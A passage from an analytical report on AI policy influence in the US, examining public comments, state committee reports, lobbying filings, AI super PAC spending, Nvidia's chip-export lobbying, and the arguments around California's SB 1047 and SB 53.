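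These figures have some bearing on the immature-science claim. Tran and colleagues see a conflict between the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking" and how little evidence it submits, and suggest that the calls may be a way to delay regulation. A thin body of science does not easily explain why companies cite so little, because universities cited plenty of evidence when they wrote to the same agencies.

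None of this shows what the agencies did with the evidence. Many of the 40 dockets never led to a rule, so Tran and colleagues had no outcome to measure. They summarise a 2026 study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules on all subjects, issued between 2017 and 2023. It found that when agencies cited a public comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

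A regulator who quotes a company's point about China or immature science in the preamble to a rule may therefore be preparing to reject it. *When Will They Listen?* reports a somewhat higher rate of change for rules with large economic effects, where agencies made some change on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, and substantive requests much less often. Agencies answered challenges to a rule's legal basis at length but rarely changed policy in response. The two studies count different things, but both suggest that the detail of an agency's reply is a poor measure of a comment's influence.

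Other researchers have found that business comments influence final rules more than other groups' comments do. If that also holds for AI, the reason is more likely to be businesses' resources, their access to officials or the threat of a lawsuit than the amount of published evidence they supply.

### What people asked for in the AI Action Plan

In January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to draw up a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". On 6 February, the White House asked the public for ideas, and it later published 10,068 responses. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to label the whole set by type of sender and by outlook, such as "Accelerationist" or "Safety Advocate".

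After discarding 485 comments as vague or off-topic, they had 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from what they called civil society. This last group includes thousands of individuals, but also trade associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce and companies outside the technology industry such as JPMorgan Chase.

The companies all supported American leadership and mostly wanted light regulation. OpenAI, Meta and Google asked for federal preemption of state AI laws. The venture capital firm True Ventures said that state requirements to assess an algorithm's impact would hurt start-ups and American competitiveness, which combines the growth and competition arguments. Microsoft and IBM put more weight on trust and documentation, but preferred voluntary standards. Anthropic wanted to require developers to test their models if there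 was evidence of critical national security risks, and asked for stronger export controls.

Advocacy groups had different priorities. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted regular audits for bias, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted the public to have a say before agencies bought AI systems. Other groups asked for ways to challenge a harmful decision. Several hundred more comments made no detailed proposals but objected strongly to AI, often because developers had trained it on creative work without permission.

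The administration published the plan in July 2025. Its three pillars were innovation, infrastructure and global influence, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). IAPP's *AI in every home* reports that the plan went further than commenters had suggested on energy and building permits for data centres, partly by cutting environmental rules. Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* reports that the plan also promised to export American AI systems to allies and enforce export controls more tightly.

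Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* reports that Meta and IBM welcomed parts of the plan, while more than 100 civil society and academic groups signed a rival "People's AI Action Plan". The administration kept some support for testing AI systems, but Anthropic did not get everything it wanted. Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes the company as still calling for strict export controls and transparency standards. The industry's main request, full preemption of state AI laws, required Congress to act, and the Senate had already voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on those laws from a budget bill.

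The plan clearly resembles the industry's comments more than the advocacy groups', but this is weak evidence that the comments persuaded the administration, because Trump had set the goal of dominance two weeks before anyone could comment. Companies that wrote about winning the race were repeating the administration's own aim, and had good reason to do so. MeriTalk reported that the R Street Institute, a think tank, said the plan met one of its recommendations, but R Street already shared the administration's preference for light regulation.

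Carvão and colleagues finished their paper in June, before the plan came out, so they could not compare requests with results. That comparison is now possible, and it would be most informative for requests the administration had not already signalled it would grant. If the administration adopted more of these from companies than from other groups, that would be better evidence of company influence, but it would not show which argument worked.

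The number of comments on each side isn't a reliable guide to public opinion either, because it depends on who hears about a consultation. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared government consultations on AI in three countries and found that the mix of respondents varied with how each government asked for views. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the responses and firms sent almost 24%, a far larger business share than in the American data.

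### Reports by state AI committees

In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI before legislating, and analysed the reports that 18 of them had published. Responsible governance was a stated motive in 15 reports, economic growth in 11 and better government services in ten.

The committees gave AI's benefits more attention than its risks. Migineishvili and colleagues scored each report from zero to two on how fully it discussed the benefits in each of nine areas, and did the same for the risks. For government services, the 18 reports scored a total of 30 out of 36 on benefits and 21 on risks. No report mentioned any risk for agriculture.

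Migineishvili and colleagues conclude that industry voices carried "disproportionate weight". Their clearest example is New Jersey, where 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and only three from civic groups. The paper has no similar count for the other 17 states, and it can't show that different participants would have produced a different report. Some of the recommendations were not what a company opposed to regulation would want. Texas's committee, for example, proposed mandatory risk assessments for high-risk uses of AI by both government and private companies. Migineishvili and colleagues also cite research that found states with AI committees more likely to pass consumer protection laws, although this may be because states already interested in regulation are more likely to set up a committee.

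Vermont's committee, which reported in 2020, advised against new state regulation specific to AI "at this time" but called for "immediate investment" in the technology. New Jersey's committee rejected the view that the state should wait to adopt generative AI until it was better understood, because delay would make adoption harder. Uncertainty can be a reason to delay using a technology as well as regulating it, but neither committee recommended slowing adoption because of it.

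None of the 18 reports mentioned the risk that an AI system might pursue its own goals against human wishes, while 48% of the comparison research documents did. This is probably the most useful count for judging the future-solution claim, because that claim is very unlikely to have shaped reports that never mention the alignment problem. It could still matter to legislators who deal with frontier models.

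Only one report mentioned "competitive dynamics", a category that covers the danger that a race will make developers careless. This is nearly the opposite of the competition argument, which claims that a country must race to win, so the count is little evidence of how often that argument was made. Several committees did want their states to stay ahead economically, but that concern is closer to the growth argument.

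### How to count the missing claim

None of these researchers counted promises of future technical fixes separately. Schiff's ethics list includes every word that begins with "safe", so it would match a demand for safety rules, a boast about a company's safeguards and a promise that AI will soon be safe. Carvão and colleagues told their AI model to label a comment "Safety Advocate" if it called for alignment or safeguards, so the label combines faith in technical work with support for regulation. Tran and colleagues counted sources, and Migineishvili and colleagues counted risks and benefits.

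A better method would code each reason a speaker gives instead of the subject of the whole text, so one passage could receive several codes. The coder would skip any passage that takes no position on a binding rule. In the rest, the coder would record each reason and whether the speaker uses it to support, oppose or delay the rule. A reason about technical safety work would count as a technical-fix argument only if the speaker used it to oppose or delay a rule. The coder would then sort these arguments into the three forms, according to whether they relied on future research, existing protections or the weakness of current knowledge.

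Some of the Action Plan comments show how this would work:

| Commenter and reason | Position | Code |
|---|---|---|
| IBM: open models will lead to technical breakthroughs that increase safety | Against restricting open models | Future-solution claim |
| IBM: restrictions would slow the US in the technological race | Against restricting open models | Competition argument |
| Anthropic: evidence of critical security risks would justify required tests | For a rule | Safety reason for regulation |
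| True Ventures: start-ups can't afford large compliance budgets | Against developer liability | Growth argument |
| Andreessen Horowitz: rules should not rest on "speculative fear" | Against early rules | No proven harm |

Of the comments that Carvão and colleagues quote, IBM's comes closest to a future-solution claim, and IBM made it alongside a competition argument. The claim is narrow because IBM was defending open models and did not say that researchers would solve alignment. The last row has its own code because doubting that a danger exists is different from saying that the science of safety is too young.

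A program could do the first search, but people would have to check what it found, because the claim seems to be rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 comments make the claim, and that a program finds 90 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 288 comments, 198 of them by mistake. The real error rate may be higher, since the two AI models that Carvão and colleagues tried disagreed on about 15% of their labels for outlook. Coders would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged comments to estimate how often the program missed the claim. The Action Plan comments would be a good place to start, since they are public and Carvão and colleagues have released their labels.

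## Lobbying disclosures and campaign money

Much of the effort to influence AI policy takes place in private meetings and election campaigns. US law makes organisations disclose what they spend on both, but not the arguments they make to officials.

### What a lobbying filing contains

Federal lobbyists report to Congress every quarter. The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) annual audit, *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), sets out who must file. A lobbying firm has to register for any client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying, and an organisation with its own lobbyists has to register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 a quarter. A person counts as a lobbyist for a client only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying, so a chief executive who has one meeting with a senator usually doesn't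 count.

Each filing lists the client, the lobbyists, the total amount, the general subjects and the specific bills. It also lists the chambers and agencies the lobbyists contacted, but under the official instructions, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Page Two*, filers should leave out "the individual office". Filers need not state which side the client took on a bill, report what its lobbyists argued, or divide the money among subjects.

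The information in the filings seems fairly reliable. From a sample of 101 reports, GAO estimated that lobbyists could document the amount reported in 94% of filings and the full list of lobbyists in 80%. But about 22% may have failed to disclose properly that a lobbyist used to work in government. The law doesn't require GAO to check whether the filings cover all the lobbying that took place, and some related work doesn't appear in them. For example, the defence company TurbineOne gets advice on its AI messaging from a lobbying firm that isn't registered to lobby for it.

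The chip designer Nvidia (2026) reported spending $1.29 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. It mentioned AI under all five subject headings in its filing (trade, energy, labour and competition, computers, and defence). Under trade, it listed three bills on chip exports but didn't state whether it supported or opposed them.

Four of the five lobbyists on the filing had worked in government. One had been chief counsel to Zoe Lofgren, who later wrote the letter against SB 1047. Another had been legislative director to Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who, according to NOTUS, has advocated strong export controls on AI chips. The filing shows that Nvidia contacted the House of Representatives, but not whether either lobbyist spoke to their former employer or whether any such conversation had an effect.

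### Why totals for AI lobbying differ

The best-known count comes from Public Citizen, a consumer group that supports AI regulation. Tanglis and O’Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, searched House filings for mentions of AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. They found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, had lobbied on at least one of these in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. About 90% of those 3,570 had filings that mentioned AI directly. The count weights all these lobbyists equally, regardless of how much time they spent on AI.

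Because one lobbyist can have several clients, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client and found 6,110. It is easy to mistake this for a number of people, as Moore (2026), in *AI Boom on K Street*, did. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairings, and software and services companies alone for 1,448, or about 24%. (Tanglis and O'Grady put the software share at 30%, which is close to its share of the corporate pairings.)

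Counts of organisations vary too. Tanglis and O'Grady found 1,024 clients that lobbied on these subjects during 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) cites a Financial Times analysis that found just over 500 in the first half of the year.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. This overstates what those firms received for AI work, because it counts the full amount of any filing that matched its keywords, even if AI was one subject among ten. It also misses spending on in-house lobbyists, which companies report in their own filings. The keywords include "internet of things" and "smart glasses" but not "semiconductor", so they would miss a filing that described the work only as "related to international trade in the semiconductor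 industry". The firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck used those words for its work for Nvidia, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025).

Applying each rule to Nvidia's filing for early 2026 shows how much depends on the method:

| What the researcher counts | What Nvidia's filing adds |
|---|---|
| People who lobbied on AI (Tanglis and O'Grady) | 5 people |
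| Clients that lobbied on AI (Tanglis and O'Grady) | 1 client |
| Payments to outside firms (Bloomberg Government) | $0 |
| All lobbying by companies that work on AI | $1,290,000 |
| Trade issues only, if each heading cost the same | $258,000 |

The last row is the most relevant to how much Nvidia spent lobbying on chip exports, but it depends on an assumption that nobody can check, because Nvidia reported a single sum for all its lobbying.

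### What the leading companies spent in 2026

Most reports on individual companies use the fourth rule, which counts all of a company's federal lobbying. The table's first-quarter figures come from the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group. Its second-quarter figures come from Issue One (2026), which tracks money in politics, and from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The lobbying issues listed are from the second quarter, except for Nvidia's, which are from the first.

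| Company | January–March | April–June | Main issues listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $6.0 million | Online child safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy infrastructure |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $2.0 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, defence procurement |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million | Chip exports, energy, quantum computing, competition policy |
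| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy |

Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, again the most of any large technology company. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the figures in the table add up to only $4.4 million. The group may have added the outside firms' filings to the companies' own, which could count some of the money twice, so its growth rate is probably more useful than its total.

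The issue lists give little evidence of which arguments the companies made. Anthropic listed "AI safety standards," which could mean mandatory tests or voluntary ones that would make a law unnecessary. It also listed "export controls." The company has long wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and its models went offline. Its lobbyists could have spent that quarter asking for stricter controls on chips, looser controls on models, or both.

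### The AI industry's campaign money

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports. Two super PAC networks were active on AI in the 2026 elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes one of them, Leading the Future, as favouring light regulation and federal preemption of state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. The other network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

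Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that the group not spend it on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also donated $1 million.

Fortune (2026) reported that by late June, groups that favoured safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections and groups that favoured lighter rules had spent $22 million. These figures don't support Brendan Steinhauser's claim that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Steinhauser, who heads a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, made the claim to the Project On Government Oversight in October.

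Much of that money went to the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. One candidate was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, working from election filings, put the combined figure lower, at $21.3 million, out of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in the 23 June vote.

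The result is weak evidence that Leading the Future's money defeated Bores. Groups supporting him outspent it by nearly two to one, so he would have won if the side with more AI money always won. Lasher was also retiring congressman Jerry Nadler's choice and had help from outside the AI industry, including $10 million from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety himself, so voters did not reject a supporter of regulation in favor of an opponent. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) did not treat the result as a sign that future candidates would avoid the issue.

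The spending could still have influenced people who weren't running in that district. Newsday (2026) reported that Bores warned it would deter other state lawmakers and members of Congress. If he was right, its main effect would be to keep legislators from introducing bills, which election results can't show. Deterrence would also help explain why a group might spend $8 million to keep one person out of the 435-member House.

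Moore reports that, as of February 2026, Leading the Future's advertisements for and against candidates had mostly not mentioned AI, and compares this with how the cryptocurrency industry campaigned in 2024. These advertisements did not try to convince voters that researchers would solve alignment or that rules would help China, so they could influence legislators only as a threat. The network spent most of its money after that date, so its later advertisements may have been different.

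### What the November elections showed

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to the count Stan cites. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In October, before the vote, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

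Success rates are a misleading measure of this kind of spending. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examined the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and the model for the AI groups. A cryptocurrency newsletter reported that Fairshake had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White found that its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group can therefore raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who would have won anyway, and lawmakers who fear its record may be overestimating its power.

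*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called, spending $74.7 million on losers and $28.3 million on winners. But most of that money came from cryptocurrency, including $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio, so the total is a poor measure of how AI's own candidates did.

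Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost, including those backed by the groups that want stronger rules. Democrats won control of Congress, and a national swing is a simpler explanation for those losses than any candidate's position on AI. Public First therefore overstated the results when it described them as "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

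Voters expressed their clearest view on data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Chow (2026) also found, in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. People who object to a data centre's effect on their electricity bills may have no opinion about testing frontier models. Still, the elections gave legislators reason to think that being friendly to the AI industry could lose them votes, which might make them less receptive to all of its arguments.

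### Nvidia and chip exports

In most disputes over AI rules, the competition argument and the interests of large companies both favour fewer rules, so it is hard to tell which one moved an official. Chip exports are an exception because the two conflict. If the US is in a race with China, the obvious policy is to deny China the best chips, particularly since the American lead is largest in computing power. But Nvidia earns money by selling chips, so it benefits from fewer restrictions. An official moved only by the usual competition argument would keep the controls, while one moved only by Nvidia's influence would relax them.

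In late 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China, and lawmakers dropped provisions from the annual defence bill that would have limited such sales, as Bloomberg Government reported that December. Nvidia had lobbied on both matters. Its filing for the quarter, quoted by Quiver Quantitative, lists the defence bill, an amendment to it and the export regulations. On 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for export controls.

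This looks like a victory for a company's interest over the competition argument, but there are at least two other explanations.

Nvidia has its own competition argument. Huang has said repeatedly that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Developers who use Nvidia's chips also write their programs for its software, which makes switching expensive. He argues that if the US cuts them off, they will turn to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, which will use the revenue to improve their chips and eventually compete with American ones worldwide. Michael Intrator of CoreWeave made a similar case to senators in May 2025.

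Officials could sincerely believe this, but the argument has weaknesses. China is trying to build its own chip industry whether or not Nvidia sells there, so the sales may give it computing power without preventing its later independence. Dependence also gives Washington leverage only if it is willing to cut off supplies at some point, and Nvidia lobbies against doing so. Even if Washington never used that leverage, the US might still benefit commercially and through influence over technical standards.

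The other explanation is diplomacy. Forbes' *White House's Plan For Advanced Semiconductor Regulations Starts To Emerge* reports that the White House wanted a trade deal and prioritised not antagonising Beijing. It had used export controls as leverage in the talks, then rolled them back as tensions eased. On this account, China's government influenced the decision more than Nvidia did.

Nvidia's disclosed spending offers little evidence that it bought the result. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reports that Nvidia's lobbying costs fell from $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 to about $1.4 million in the fourth, when the decision came, while Meta spent $6.5 million. Axios (2025) had already noted in July that Nvidia was "securing major wins" with less spending than other technology giants. Nvidia may have succeeded because Huang could get a meeting with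 almost anyone, because its argument was persuasive, or because the administration wanted the same thing for other reasons, none of which would increase the spending it discloses.

Later decisions could help to separate the explanations:

- If diplomacy was decisive, controls should tighten when relations with Beijing deteriorate, even while Nvidia keeps lobbying.
- If officials accepted the dependence argument, they should be readier to sell chips that are good enough to keep Chinese customers than to sell the very best ones. They should also lose interest if those customers switch to domestic chips anyway.
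- If Nvidia's influence was decisive, officials should support whatever the company wants to sell, including its best chips.

Congress is a partial comparison because its members don't negotiate with Beijing. Critics in both parties kept pushing to restrict sales after the approval, and the three export bills in Nvidia's early 2026 filing were still pending. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would enable exporters to verify where their chips end up. The competition argument therefore still persuaded some lawmakers after the White House approved the sales. The administration talked constantly about beating China but still allowed the sale of advanced chips to it, so the usual competition argument evidently did not settle the matter, although the record doesn't establish what did.

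### Whether lobbying changes decisions

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican and critic of the technology industry, told Quartz (2025) that the industry's influence in Congress was "quite significant." Tanglis and O’Grady go further and write that the growth in AI lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their data show that lobbying grew while Congress passed no major AI law. But Congress had passed no such law in 2022 either, before the growth began, and it fails to legislate on many subjects.

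A rise in lobbying before an important vote also doesn't show that lobbying affected the vote, because companies hire lobbyists when they expect a decision. Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026) reports that after the Trump administration published a framework for AI legislation in March 2026, lobbyists said they would turn more of their attention from the White House to Congress, which would vote on any bill.

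Firms also lobby against one another. Anthropic and Nvidia disagree on chip exports, and Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI companies to respect copyright, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, an amount comparable to Nvidia's. The association's chairman said the administration's position had moved in the association's favour during the year. Corporate lobbyists therefore don't form one bloc against regulation, and adding up their spending hides the contest between them. The contest is still unequal, since unions, universities and advocacy groups together accounted for only 18% of the lobbyist–client pairings on AI.

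Heavy spending on lobbying has sometimes failed. Large technology companies spent about $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to Quartz, yet the proposed ban on state AI rules that many of them wanted failed twice that year. In Chandler, Arizona, the city council unanimously rejected a new data centre, although the former senator Kyrsten Sinema, co-chair of a trade group for AI infrastructure, had testified in favour of it.

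These defeats show that spending doesn't guarantee success, but they don't show that it has no effect. Comparing spending with results can understate the influence of lobbying, because companies may hire more lobbyists when they expect to lose than when they expect an easy win. It can also overstate the influence of super PACs, because they often support candidates who are already winning.

Lobbying may also work without changing anyone's mind. Political scientists sometimes describe it as a subsidy to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist, because it gives them research, draft amendments and lists of sympathetic colleagues. The AI industry is well placed to offer this help, since few congressional offices have technical staff. According to Moore, academics told the Associated Press that AI lobbyists have an advantage over impartial policy groups because they present their meetings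 as education about a fast-changing technology.

Zelizer's experiment fits this description, since his briefings mostly influenced legislators already inclined to support a bill. A claim about China or immature science could still affect the outcome by helping a rule's existing opponents write a better amendment or win over an undecided colleague.

A small change to the federal form, requiring filers to say whether they supported or opposed each bill, would make these questions easier to study. Researchers could then compare the two sides' efforts on the same vote and check whether members moved towards the side that contacted Congress more. They would still need drafts, letters and interviews to find out which argument the lobbyists had used.

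## US state and federal bills: the reasons given and the results

For a few US AI bills, the drafts, the letters to decision-makers and the official reasons are public, so we can compare what people asked for with what they got. Process tracing relies on two kinds of evidence. The first is facts that must hold if an explanation is right. If they don't hold, the explanation is ruled out. The second is facts that would be very surprising unless the explanation were right, such as a private memo recording that one argument settled the matter. Such memos rarely become public, so most of the conclusions here come from ruling explanations out.

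### How SB 1047 changed before the veto

California's SB 1047 covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. The computing threshold was roughly ten times what had been used to train any model that existed in June 2024, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut their models down, and assess before release whether a model could cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also required outside audits and, as of June 2024, created a state Frontier Model Division to issue guidance.

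The committee amended the bill in June in response to opponents' complaints, though not always in the way they wanted. An early draft exempted developers who certified, before training a model, that it would have no dangerous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The committee agreed and removed the exemption, so every covered developer had to assess its models. It also narrowed the shutdown duty to exclude copies a developer no longer controlled, as open-source developers had wanted. In the same round of amendments, it made the audits compulsory.

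The larger changes came on 15 August, after Anthropic had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, lists several of the company's requests in *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. Anthropic (2024) described which requests had succeeded in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom.

| What Anthropic asked for | What the August amendments did |
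|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved some of its powers to another agency |
| No enforcement before harm or an imminent risk | Narrowed it, though the attorney general could still seek court orders early |
| Remove criminal penalties for perjury | Removed them |
| Drop the duty on computing providers to check their customers | Kept it |
| Allow more time to report incidents | Made no change |
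| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Made no change |

Anthropic objected to the division because it considered binding guidance, backed by penalties that could apply before any harm occurred, too rigid for such a young technology. This was the immature-science claim applied to only one part of the bill. The evidence that the argument worked is unusually good, because Anthropic made it before the bill was changed, the change matched it, and the bill's author, Scott Wiener, said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024).

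Wiener also had a tactical reason to agree, since he needed votes and a leading developer's support could help. A political scientist told the newspaper that the changes might help the bill pass. The investors at Andreessen Horowitz (2024) also criticised the perjury clause, on 2 August. So we can be fairly confident that Anthropic's intervention mattered, but less confident that its reasoning did.

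### What the letters argued

Five letters about the bill, all from August 2024, cover most of the range of opinion. Each entry in the table records whether the writers used an argument, even briefly.

| Letter | Future solution | Present safeguards | Immature science | Competition | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August (against) | No | No | Yes, briefly | Yes | Yes |
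| Zoe Lofgren, 7 August (against) | No | No | Yes | US competitiveness, but no rival named | Yes |
| Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, 19 August (against) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, 21 August (against) | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, 21 August (cautiously favourable) | No | No | Yes, for and against the bill | No | Concern "greatly reduced" |

None of the writers said that researchers would solve alignment in time, and two said nearly the opposite. In their joint letter to the speaker of the state Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), both California Democrats, called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and gave this as a reason to reject the bill. Writers can't easily combine this technical argument with the other one, that safety will soon be solved, in the same letter.

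Anthropic came closest to forecasting technical progress, as it thought best practices might be established within two or three years. It took this as a reason to expect more detailed rules later, when the science could support them, rather than as a reason to do without rules.

Anthropic also showed that immature science can be a reason to support a bill. It warned against detailed rules too early, but argued that SB 1047 would encourage companies to develop the science, because a court deciding whether a company was liable would consider the quality of its safety protocol. Anthropic expected serious misuse within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but wasn't certain.

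Other opponents agreed that the science was young but drew the opposite conclusion. A Meta executive wrote that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety tests in the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements "premature". These objections were strongest against the ban on risky releases, because a developer could not know in advance which test results would satisfy a court. They were weaker against the duty to publish a safety protocol, because the bill left the protocol's details to the company.

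A few groups made other kinds of technical claims. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) pointed to its members' voluntary commitments to the White House, an argument close to the present-safeguards claim. NetChoice (2024), writing with other trade groups, called the harms "entirely theoretical" and cited a study concluding that language models could not acquire new skills and so posed no existential threat.

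Economic arguments were the most common. Local News Matters reported that Google warned California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and that more than 130 start-up founders joined the investor Y Combinator in saying that vague wording could "kill California tech". In the most detailed economic argument, Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would affect start-ups as well as large companies, partly because at least three existing models had already passed a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

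This was a mistake, because the bill applied that figure only to extra training of a model that was already covered, while the firm compared it with the total training of ordinary models. Its broader worry had more substance. The firm cited an estimate that the computing power used for training was growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. At that rate, if a model used a tenth of the computing power in the bill's main threshold, its successors would pass the threshold in about 20 months. But a covered model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and few start-ups could spend that much on one model.

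China appeared in three of the five letters, each time alongside a growth argument. Andreessen Horowitz said Chinese companies were catching up quickly, while Lofgren and Eshoo said the American lead was "by no means guaranteed". None of these writers explained how a law that applied mainly to a few rich companies would slow those companies enough to lose that lead. This omission matters because Anthropic, which the bill would have covered, considered the burden feasible.

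### Testing the reasons for the veto

Newsom faced opposition to the bill from fellow Democrats as well as the technology industry. *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense lobbying campaign by the industry. Roll Call (2024) reported that opponents included Google, the open-source organisation Mozilla and eight Democrats from the state's congressional delegation. Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill. A Democratic governor could find it easier to side with these colleagues than to admit giving in to companies.

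Newsom's veto message objected mainly that the bill used size thresholds, disregarded high-risk settings and lacked evidence. We can test these three objections against his decision a year later to sign Wiener's next bill, SB 53.

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and placed its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It still selected developers by size and did not depend on where anyone used the model. Business groups raised the size objection again in 2025, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a smaller developer with a powerful model, but Newsom signed the bill. So the first two objections can't have been enough on their own for him to reject a bill, unless he had changed his mind about them.

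Later events fit the evidence objection better, because they are what we would expect if Newsom had sincerely wanted a scientific basis before acting. After the veto, he asked three academics and policy experts, led by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to study how to regulate frontier models. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. Her group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener built SB 53 around parts of it.

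Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and signing of SB 53 would also make sense if he had objected mainly to the cost. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's ban on risky releases, shutdown requirement and compulsory audits. Under SB 1047, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for a later one, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold. SB 53 capped penalties at $1 million per violation. The two decisions therefore don't show whether he was waiting for evidence or for a bill that would cost companies less.

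### What changed in SB 53 and who wanted it

The bill's amendments help separate these two explanations because Newsom's experts had taken a position on some of the same questions. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The right-hand column below is an inference about which argument could explain each change.

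| Change during 2025 | Argument that could explain it |
|---|---|
| Removed independent audits, due to start in 2030 | Cost, or immature science |
| Raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million | Growth |
| Cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million | Cost |
| Removed contractors from the whistleblower protections | Cost or secrecy |
| Made risk assessments for internal use of models confidential | Secrecy or security |
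| Limited some reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm | Cost |
| Replaced the attorney general's power to change who was covered with annual advice to legislators | Fear of wider rules later |

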